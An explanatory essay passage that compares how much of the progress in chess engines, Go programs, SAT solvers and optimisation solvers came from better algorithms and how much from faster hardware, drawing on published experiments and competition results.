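A participant in the TalkChess thread *Hardware vs Software* suggested settling the argument by slowing modern programs down to the speed of old machines, which he expected to make them hundreds of rating points weaker. Hippke ran this test in *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), again using Stockfish 8. The engine did lose hundreds of points, but it stayed much stronger than the programs people had run on those machines.

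Hippke first estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In the 2021 version, he used reports of how fast Stockfish runs on real old PCs to match speeds to years more carefully, and moved the date to about 1997. Engines available at the time did not reach that level on ordinary PCs until around 2006. Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

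Hippke uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which machines are fast enough for some level of performance but the available algorithms are not good enough to reach it. In chess, the overhang lasted at most about ten years and amounted to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. It was smaller on the very slow PCs of the 1980s, where even a modern engine cannot search enough positions to play well.

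Hippke's experiment leaves out several years of progress because it used Stockfish 8, which he describes as the strongest engine of 2020. That version dates from 2016, and by August 2020 version 11 was about 150 points stronger. The speeds he matched to years before 2000 could also be off by a factor of a few. He recompiled Stockfish but otherwise left it unchanged, and he thought adapting it to old hardware might make it a few times more efficient.

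### Old programs on new computers

Christiano also wanted the reverse test, an old engine on a modern machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes two attempts. In the one covering the shorter period, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, but the old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one.

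Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times the compute. That is 50% of the 379-point gap on the public rating list and 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke credited algorithms with the remaining 50 to 70% of the progress. The share is similar when measured in doublings of compute instead of rating points. Hardware contributed three doublings (a factor of eight) and algorithms five (a factor of 32), so algorithms account for 5/8, or about 63%. All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that the result would hold for longer ones.

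To cover a longer period, Hippke chose Rebel 6. Lejeune notes in *Retrospect Match* that Rebel was second on the Swedish list in 1994 and 1995, so it fairly represents the best software of its time. On modern hardware, it lost all of its first 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then rented a server and ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 points behind, plus or minus 63.

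Rebel had been rated 2,415 on a Pentium PC, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 at the speed used in the test, a gap of 1,215 points. If 941 of those points remained when both programs ran on the same modern machine, Rebel had gained only 274 points from the new hardware, which supplied about 200 times the compute of the Pentium. Hippke attributed 23% of the progress to hardware and 77% to algorithms.

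The hardware estimate of 274 points is fragile because it is a residual that depends on two ratings from different lists. Any mismatch between the lists changes the estimate by the same amount. If the true gap between the ratings were 100 points larger, hardware would account for 28% of the improvement instead of 23%. The test also lacks one of the four combinations of program and hardware needed to calculate a Shapley share, because Hippke did not run Stockfish 13 at the speed of a 1990s PC. If Stockfish 13 lost about 430 points at that speed, as Stockfish 8 did over a similar slowdown, the Shapley share of algorithms would be 71%.

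The Crafty and Rebel tests differ most in how many points each doubling of speed adds. Hyatt's figure was 80, while Rebel gained 274 points over nearly eight doublings, or about 36 per doubling. At Hyatt's rate, the faster machine would have given Rebel about 600 points, and hardware and algorithms would have contributed equally.

### Why the level of play changes the answer

Christiano used Hippke's curves to estimate how much each kind of progress would have saved a competitor in the 1995 world computer chess championship, which the engine Fritz won. A competitor with the algorithms of Stockfish 8 could have won using about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute, and one with modern hardware and the old algorithms could have won while spending well under a thousandth as much as the winner. On a log scale, algorithms account for at most 36% of the combined saving, which is close to Hyatt's figure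 of one third.

The ranking reverses if the goal is to play at the level of 2015. Modern hardware cannot bring a 1995 program to that level, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the one before. Rebel, for example, was still 941 points behind Stockfish 13 with 200 times its original compute. Even if it kept gaining 36 points per doubling, it would need about 26 more doublings, or some 70 million times the compute of the modern machine. Since the gains shrink, it would need even more than that, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

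A modern algorithm can therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of 50 at the 1995 level and by a factor of many millions at today's level. In Christiano's terms, the first figure measures better software alone, and the second also includes adaptation to bigger computers.

| Comparison | Software compared | How the gain was measured | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt | Crafty, 1995 and 2010 | Points gained by one program | About a third |
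| Don | Same, with Rybka 4 as the 2010 engine | Points, converted to doublings | Just over half |
| Christiano | Fritz in 1995 and Stockfish 8 | Compute needed to win in 1995 | At most 36% |
| Hippke | Stockfish 3 and 13 | Points in very fast games | 50 to 70% |
| Hippke | Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Points, with the old program moved to a new machine | 77% |

The length of the period matters for the same reason. Hippke estimated that hardware explains about half of the progress over ten years but only about 22% over 25 years, because an old program gets less and less out of each new generation of machines. In a reply to Christiano, a reader sketched the pattern with a formula. Suppose that a rating equals the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus the passage of time, which stands for steady progress in software. If compute grows exponentially and t is time in suitable units, the rating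 rises at a rate of

1/t + 1

The first term is hardware's contribution and the second is software's. Hardware dominates while t is less than 1, and software dominates after that. The formula is only a rough fit by eye, but if it is approximately right, there is no fixed ratio between the two contributions in chess.

Regan describes a 2014 contest in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat an engine from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times as fast. At the high level these engines had reached, a decade of better software mattered more than a fiftyfold increase in speed.

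### Neural networks and the cost of training

Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network called NNUE to evaluate positions. Programmers used to choose which features the evaluation function counted, whereas a network learns from a very large number of example positions. Leela Chess Zero relies more heavily on a larger network, which runs best on graphics chips. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a 1990s PC, but that its strength grew slightly faster as compute increased, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement.

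With neural networks, much of the computation also takes place in training, before the game. Hippke notes that training a network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. Tests that equalise the number of positions searched per move leave out the training compute, so the gains from it count as better algorithms. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the recent gains in game-playing programs came mainly from hardware that made training practical, since the search methods were old. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old engine's developers could have obtained. He chose Stockfish 8 for his comparison because it has no network.

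By that standard, both of Hippke's results for Stockfish 13 overstate the contribution of algorithms, though nobody has measured by how much. The same problem affects earlier engines to a lesser degree. Their developers set the weights in the evaluation function by playing huge numbers of test games, and many engines consult tables of solved endgames. The tables for all positions with up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes and required a supercomputer to produce. Hippke estimates that they add about 50 Elo.

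Recent ratings show that neural networks have spread widely among chess engines. Rebel's author, Ed Schröder, returned with a version that uses one, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rated it at 3,544, five points below Stockfish 12. According to Schröder in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish beat Leela in six successive finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish could use up to 512 processor threads, while Leela had eight Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, and Schröder asked whether that was fair. Comparing positions per second would not settle this, because Leela does far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish does.

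## How much of the improvement in Go programs came from better algorithms?

The search methods that made chess engines strong worked badly in Go. From 2006 programmers replaced them with a new kind of search, and about ten years later Google's AI laboratory DeepMind combined that search with neural networks in its program AlphaGo. Both changes made programs much stronger, but they also let programs benefit from far more computation, so the gains are hard to divide between algorithms and hardware.

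### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 9 dan. Professionals have their own dan ranks. A weaker player can take handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. Each stone makes up for roughly one rank, so handicap games also give a way to rate players. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a 6-dan player who gives an opponent 11 stones as a 6-kyu player. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) equates one amateur dan rank with about 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning an even game.

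### Why chess methods failed

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, so looking four levels ahead means evaluating almost four billion positions instead of 1.5 million. Each position is also harder to evaluate. A chess engine gets a fair estimate by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a group that looks safe may be lost many moves later. Researchers had long thought it infeasible to write a good evaluation function for Go.

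Monte Carlo tree search does without one. The program builds a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree. At each point it picks the move with the best average result so far plus a bonus, which shrinks as the program tries that move more often.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It finishes the game from there with fast, partly random moves for both sides. This is called a playout or rollout.
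4. It adds the result to the average of every move on the path.

After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The average result of many random games is better evidence about a position than the result of one, and the tree grows deepest where the moves look promising. With unlimited repetitions, the search would converge on perfect play.

### About one stone a year

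Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the oldest results come from the Ing Challenges, which ran until 2000. Each year's best program played young trainees of about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as the program's handicap shrank. Progress averaged a little under a stone a year, but the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and did not change in another three years. The program Zen19 later gained close to one dan a year against people on the KGS Go server, and other programs there improved at about the same rate.

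None of these records held the hardware fixed. Owners could run their programs on any machine and tended to bring more powerful ones to the more important tournaments. The estimates for years before programs played on KGS are also partly guesswork, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

To judge the effect of hardware, Grace used tests that varied the number of playouts per move. One from 2008 compared MoGo, then among the best programs, with the much weaker FatMan. MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, so its better software cut the playouts needed by a factor of 16. Each doubling from there added roughly 100 Elo to either program, though the gains shrank as the number of playouts grew. The gains also shrank in a 2011 test of the program Pachi.

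Grace considered these results consistent with hardware accounting for around half of all progress, but they are only weak evidence for that share. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months and each doubling adds 100 points, hardware adds 67 points a year, which is 29% of a 230-point stone. A stone is probably worth fewer points among weaker players, whose results are less predictable. At 150 points per stone, the share would be 44%. The tests covered only Monte Carlo programs, so they don't measure how much hardware helped the programs of the 1980s and 1990s.

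A later tournament by Silver and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the new search contributed. GNU Go, which used the best search methods from before Monte Carlo tree search, had a rating of 431 on one processor, while Pachi had 1,298 on sixteen. If Pachi lost 100 points each time the number of processors was halved, it would still be more than 450 points ahead on one processor, which is over half of the original gap.

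### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. This network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of it then played against its own earlier versions, and training made the winner's moves more likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind then used the copy to produce 30 million games and trained the value network to predict the winner of each game from one position in it.

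In the first step of the search, AlphaGo's bonus for a move is proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore spends most of its effort on moves that a strong player might choose. In the third step, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a playout.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, although each evaluation took far more computation than a traditional one.

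### How much of the jump came from hardware?

Silver and colleagues published ratings for AlphaGo on several machines and for other programs. GPUs are the graphics chips that ran its networks.

| Program | Ordinary processors | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the tournament | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo without its networks | 48 | 0 | 1,457 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
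| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

The match version of AlphaGo was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) pointed out that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly better than the older programs. That version was 252 points stronger than Crazy Stone. If this gap measures the gain from better algorithms, they account for 21% of the total improvement and hardware accounts for 79%. Using the version with two GPUs instead raises the share from algorithms to 67%.

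The one-GPU version's rating probably understates the method's strength. Its 40 parallel searches all shared one GPU. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, while going from four to eight added only 40. The one-GPU version also had two seconds per move, compared with up to five for Crazy Stone.

There is no result for the reverse test, running Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's cluster. The cluster had about 38 times as many ordinary processors as Crazy Stone used, or just over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the extra processors would have added about 520 points, leaving 57% of the jump to algorithms. That share would be larger if each doubling added less than the one before. But Crazy Stone could not have used the cluster's GPUs, and AlphaGo's networks would have been very slow without them.

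The policy and value networks together added 1,433 rating points on the single machine with eight GPUs. The Shapley method assigns 886 of these points to the policy network and 547 to the value network.

As in the chess tests, these comparisons leave out the compute used in training. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks on the first policy network, a day on an improved copy of it and a week on the value network, or roughly 1,450 GPU-days in total. Once trained, the policy network had a rating of 1,517 without any search, more than 200 points above Pachi running 400,000 playouts a move.

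### AlphaGo and the earlier trend

At 230 points per rank, the match version was about five stones stronger than Crazy Stone, which is five years of progress at the earlier pace. The version that ran on a single machine with eight GPUs was about four stones stronger.

AlphaGo's jump looks smaller beside the longer trend, because progress had slowed before it. Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 but was only at 6 dan by the time of DeepMind's tournament. If it had gained a stone a year, it would have been at about 9 dan by late 2015, roughly two stones below the match version of AlphaGo. Brundage notes that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, a prediction that was off by about one year.

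Other programs were also improving quickly by then. Facebook's Darkforest, which used neural networks, had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage argued that AlphaGo's lead partly reflected greater effort, since it had a team of 15 to 20 people and an unusually large cluster, while most earlier programs were written by individuals, pairs or university groups. Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argued instead that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing very little innovation relative to earlier AI. His argument does not depend on the exact size of the jump, but it is stronger if AlphaGo is compared with the slow trend of 2011 to 2015 than with the trend of the previous three decades.

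### Later versions and KataGo

AlphaGo became stronger over successive versions while using less hardware to play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports the ratings of the Fan, Lee and Zero versions.

| Version | Playing hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2016–17) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
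| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the gains in efficiency first to hardware and later to algorithms. Master, a later version of AlphaGo, was rated 1,119 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol and used a twelfth as many TPUs, so the number of chips used in play cannot explain the improvement. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, combined the policy and value networks into one, and dropped playouts. After three days of training it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none, and it reached full strength after 40 days.

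*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. The main Go run still took a lot of computation, about 41 TPU-years according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu's own program, KataGo, surpassed ELF after 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of chip, which is about a 50-fold improvement in efficiency, or between five and six doublings.

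Wu removed KataGo's techniques one at a time in two-day training runs and measured how much longer the program then took to reach the same strength:

| Technique | Training compute saved |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and the final owner of each point | 1.65-fold |
| Combining information from the whole board within the network | 1.60-fold |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55-fold |
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37-fold |
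| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30-fold |
| Exploring unlikely moves, then discarding the bad ones from the training data | 1.25-fold |

The largest saving comes from more detailed feedback. From a loss alone, the network can normally learn only that something went wrong. If it also predicts who will own each part of the board, a wrong prediction about a corner shows where the mistake was. The network also needs thorough searches to learn good moves and many finished games to learn who wins, so KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest. This let it finish more games with the same compute.

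The six factors multiply to a 9.1-fold saving, which is 56% of the 50-fold saving on a log scale. Wu suspected that the true figure was higher, because several techniques helped more as training went on. He attributed some of the remaining gap to differences in implementation. He also did not test the effect of starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages, as KataGo did. The 50-fold figure depends on which program KataGo is compared with, since it was only about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, another replication.

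Developers used the savings to build stronger programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the network that surpassed ELF. The savings don't automatically carry over to other games. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), chess may need a different balance between finishing more games and searching more positions.

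### Trading training compute for playing compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved copies at different stages of training. In the range between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo.

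He then varied the amount of search on the 9 by 9 board. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the playing compute, until its search was down to a single position. Jones had not expected training to substitute so easily for search. He explains that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

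If Jones's rates held in Go, achieving AlphaGo Master's gain through longer training alone would have required about an eightfold increase in training compute to make up for using a twelfth of the TPUs, and about another 170-fold increase to add 1,119 points. Growth of more than a thousandfold in under a year is implausible, so better methods probably supplied much of the gain. Jones did not test Go, however. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar relationship between ratings and training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but both games are much smaller than Go.

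## Did SAT solvers gain more from new algorithms or from new machines?

Researchers can measure SAT solvers by counting how many problems from a fixed set they solve within a time limit, whereas chess and Go ratings depend on which opponents a program meets. The time-leap experiment also tested both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new machines.

### How a solver searches

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, concerns a formula whose variables can each be true or false. The solver must find values that make the whole formula true, or show that none exist. Solvers usually read the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example:

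(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Making A and C true and B false satisfies all three clauses. The only other solution makes B true and A and C false. Adding the clauses (not A or B) and (A or not B) would rule out both solutions, so the correct answer would be "unsatisfiable".

Engineers use solvers to check chip designs, among other things. They can write a formula that is true only if a circuit gives a wrong output, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" means the circuit is correct. Trying every combination of values is hopeless, since 100 variables already have about 10^30 combinations. As *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* notes, SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete. A method that solved every SAT problem quickly would therefore also solve a very large class of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found one, so progress consists of getting faster on the kinds of formula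 that people want to solve.

The standard method in the early 1990s was DPLL, named after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. In the example, if A is true, the second clause requires C to be true, and the third then requires B to be false. If the solver reaches a contradiction, it undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

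DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a larger formula contains the clauses (not A or not B or C) and (not A or not B or not C), so A and B cannot both be true. A solver that makes A true, guesses ten unrelated variables and then makes B true will reach a contradiction. It may reach the same contradiction for every combination of the ten variables, up to 1,024 times.

Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, replaced DPLL from the late 1990s. It combines several techniques:

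- **Learned clauses.** The solver traces the contradiction back to A and B and adds the clause (not A or not B) to the formula, so it never makes that mistake again.
- **Backjumping.** It returns directly to its guess about A, skipping the ten unrelated guesses, and makes B false.
- **Watched literals.** A clause forces a value only when all but one of its alternatives have failed. The solver therefore watches two alternatives in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails.
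- **Branching heuristics.** The solver chooses which variable to guess next by rules that favour those involved in recent contradictions.

### Competition records from 2007 to 2011

Grace took her main SAT data from the SAT Competition, which runs all its entrants on the same hardware. The organisers reuse some instances, as they call the individual problems. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that solvers had finished in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. For each one, she divided the best time in the later contest by the best time in the earlier one. The average ratio was 0.65, so the time needed fell by 35% in two years, or 19% a year. The doubling time of solving speed was therefore:

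ln 2 / −ln(0.81) ≈ 3.3 years

This is slower than Moore's law. If hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months to two years, algorithms added about 50 to 60% as many doublings as hardware, near the bottom of Grace's overall range of 50 to 100%. But the processors available to SAT solvers were no longer improving that fast. The contest's 2011 machines had a lower clock speed than those of 2007 and 2009, although they were newer and had more memory.

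The average also combines two very different rates. Times fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009, when the hardware stayed the same, and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Grace thought the new machines were too similar to the old ones to explain the difference.

Harder instances improved most:

| Best time in the earlier contest | Instances | Fall in time per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
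| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% | 7.4 years |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% | 4.6 years |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% | 2.5 years |

Some of this pattern may be due to chance. Solving times vary, so an instance that happened to take unusually long in one contest would probably take less time in the next, even if no solver had improved.

In her summary, Grace gives a range of 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. The 19% in her detailed results is above that range. The contest organisers generate new random problems each time, so for those she compared problems of the same type. Times fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile of difficulty and by 29%, also above her range, at the 75th. Developers could not have tuned their solvers to these particular problems, so the progress on them suggests that such tuning does not explain most of the gains elsewhere.

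Even 19% may be too low. Grace pointed out that her method gives too much weight to instances that solvers happened to finish unusually quickly in the earlier contest. She also averaged the ratios themselves, and averaging their logarithms would have given a faster rate. Finally, her average leaves out instances that no solver could finish in the earlier contest, so it misses the progress that made them solvable.

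Records collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva show much faster progress. One instance took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The first drop, a 16,000-fold speedup in two years, coincided with the arrival of Grasp, an early solver that learned clauses. But Marques-Silva chose the instances to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, and the hardware used is unknown.

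He also recorded much slower progress on some problems. The best time on one hardware-checking problem fell from 99 seconds with a 2003 solver to 72 seconds with a 2008 solver, or about 6% a year. None of his solvers finished the problem c6288 within the 1,800-second limit.

### The time-leap experiment

Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran the experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* on 200 instances, mostly drawn from contests held in 2009 and 2012. The 1999 machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the 2019 one had Intel Xeon processors. Besides the 900-second time limit, the team set a 512 MB memory limit on both machines, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of larger memories.

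In the 2020 version, the best old solver solved 73 instances on the old machine and 93 on the new one. The best new solver solved 106 on the old machine and 195 on the new one. The new solver therefore added 33 instances on the old machine and 102 on the new one, an average of 67.5 out of a total gain of 122. This gives algorithms a Shapley share of 55% and hardware 45%. The new solver alone added 33 instances and the new machine alone added 20, so more than half of the gain, 69 instances, appeared only when the two were combined.

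That last result depended on a faulty solver. The figure of 73 came from Grasp, which gained only three instances from the new machine. For the 2021 version of the paper, the team checked the solvers' answers and found that a bug in the way Grasp read its input made it behave unpredictably. Another old solver, zChaff, had given nine wrong answers. The team replaced both and reran the experiment, with the new machine at a slightly lower speed:

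| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |

The best old solver on the new machine and the best new solver on the old machine each solve 105 instances. Either change alone adds 62 instances to the original 43, so algorithms and hardware each have a Shapley share of exactly half. Making both changes adds 145 instances, of which 21, or 14%, depend on combining the two.

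The even split also holds for comparisons that don't use the best solvers. In the table below, "any of the three" counts an instance as solved if at least one of the three solvers from that period solved it. The last column shows how much of the gain is left after subtracting the effects of each change alone.

| What is compared | Algorithms' share | Gain from the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver, 2020 version | 55% | 57% |
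| Best solver, 2021 version | 50% | 14% |
| Average solver, 2021 version | 51% | 31% |
| Any of the three solvers, 2021 version | 47% | −5% |

The share stays close to half, but the gain from the combination varies too much to show much about how solvers and machines interact. That gain is negative in the last row partly because the new solvers together solved 198 of the 200 instances on the new machine, which left almost no room for improvement.

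Solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods show more clearly that the benefit of faster hardware depends on the algorithm. He wrote them all in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks, so they differ mainly in their algorithms. His DPLL solver, which represents the older method, solved six instances on both the old machine and the new one, while his newer CDCL solver went from 30 to 98. This fits the way search trees grow. If each extra variable doubles the work, a machine 32 times as fast can handle only five more variables in the same time. A CDCL solver can often avoid that doubling by learning clauses.

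MapleSat19, which won the main solver contest in 2019, nearly matched Glucose on the new machine but solved 33 fewer instances on the old one. The team had no firm explanation, but suspected that the solver's developers had tuned it to modern processors, which have much larger caches (fast memory built into the chip).

### Newer and harder problems

The even split applies to problems that a 1999 computer could attempt. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, ran solvers from three decades on identical modern hardware, using the problems of several past competitions. They wanted to answer other researchers who had claimed that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost twenty years. The table shows how many instances some of these solvers finished from two of the competitions:

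| Solver | 2011 competition (300 instances) | 2022 competition (400 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 77 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 205 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 |

Between 2003 and 2021, better algorithms doubled the number of instances from 2011 that a solver could finish and almost quadrupled the number from 2022. As in chess, algorithms seem to matter more when the task is harder. The newer instances may also favour newer solvers, because contestants have to submit some of the instances and developers work with similar problems.

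The figures don't settle the argument about breakthroughs. No winner after 2008 improved on its predecessors as much as the early CDCL solvers improved on DPLL, but the gains since then add up to 94 of the 2022 instances.

Both experiments leave out parallel solvers, which can use the many processors of newer machines. In the 2026 competition, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the best sequential solver solved 276 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Mallob, a parallel solver, solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds each. The 32-core run had 6.4 times as much processor time per instance as the sequential run and solved 24 more. The 800-core run had five times as much processor time as the 32-core run and solved only one more, but in a fifth of the time limit. The additional cores therefore mainly made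 solving faster. Using them also requires new algorithms, because the cores waste work unless they share learned clauses.

### Solvers that AI systems improved

In 2025, researchers began to use large language models to improve whole solvers, whereas earlier systems had mostly rewritten selected parts. Sun found that a solver with heuristics written by language models outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem collections and Kissat, one of the strongest modern solvers, on four. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) improved the widely used solver Z3 by 11% on the competition's PAR-2 score, which is the average solving time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit.

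In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the complete code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each round of their system, SATLUTION, one agent planned changes and another edited the code. The system then checked that the new solver's answers were correct and timed it on the 2024 instances. Over 70 rounds, it automatically discarded 11 versions that crashed on some instances, four that failed the correctness checks and nine that were much slower. The agents still needed some human guidance, and those that started without human-written rules did consistently worse.

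Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 400 instances of the 2025 competition, which the agents had not seen. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 instances, compared with 334 for the official winner and 331 for the runner-up on the same machines. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives official counts of 327 for the winner and 321 for the runner-up. The change of hardware alone therefore added seven to ten solved instances, not much less than SATLUTION's lead of 13 over the winner.

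In the tests by Biere and colleagues, the 2021 contest winner solved 47 more of the instances from 2022 than the 2016 winner did, a gain of about nine a year. At that rate, SATLUTION was roughly a year and a half ahead of the 2025 winner. Part of this algorithmic progress came from hardware, since the system tested its solvers on a cluster of 800 nodes.

Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, as human-designed, but language models helped improve it too. According to *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, its developers used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to generate new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. The winner's lead came from satisfiable instances, of which it solved 173 to the runner-up's 163. The runner-up solved more unsatisfiable ones, 158 to 154.

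The SAT Competition now has separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can win their own awards but not the regular prizes (*Competition Tracks*). The regular main-track winner in 2026 combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries in a formula so that the solver does not have to search equivalent cases more than once.

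## How much faster did algorithms make linear and integer programming?

In tests on many problems, better algorithms made solvers roughly nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on integer programs between about 2001 and 2020, while hardware made them about 20 times as fast. The most quoted comparison of algorithms and hardware is based on a single planning problem, which reportedly became 43 million times as fast to solve in fifteen years, with algorithms contributing far more than hardware.

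### Linear and integer programs

A linear program asks for the best plan when both the goal and the limits are weighted sums. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on a table and $400 on a cabinet. A table takes six boards and one day of work, and a cabinet takes four boards and two days. The workshop has 24 boards and six days. With t tables and c cabinets, and profit in hundreds of dollars, the problem is:

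maximise 5t + 4c

subject to 6t + 4c ≤ 24 (boards), t + 2c ≤ 6 (days), and t, c ≥ 0

The best plan is three tables and one and a half cabinets, for a profit of $2,100.

The workshop can't use half a cabinet. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem an integer program, or a mixed-integer program if only some quantities have to be whole. Rounding the first answer does not give the best plan. Rounding up to three tables and two cabinets would take 26 boards, more than the workshop has, and rounding down to three tables and one cabinet would earn only $1,900. The best whole-number plan is four tables and no cabinets, which earns $2,000.

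Requiring variables to be whole numbers makes a linear program much harder to solve in general. A variable that must be 0 or 1 can stand for "false" or "true", so the SAT clause (A or B) becomes a + b ≥ 1. A method that solved every integer program quickly would therefore also solve every SAT problem quickly. Linear programs without the whole-number requirement avoid this difficulty, and solvers routinely handle ones with millions of variables.

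### How solvers find the best plan

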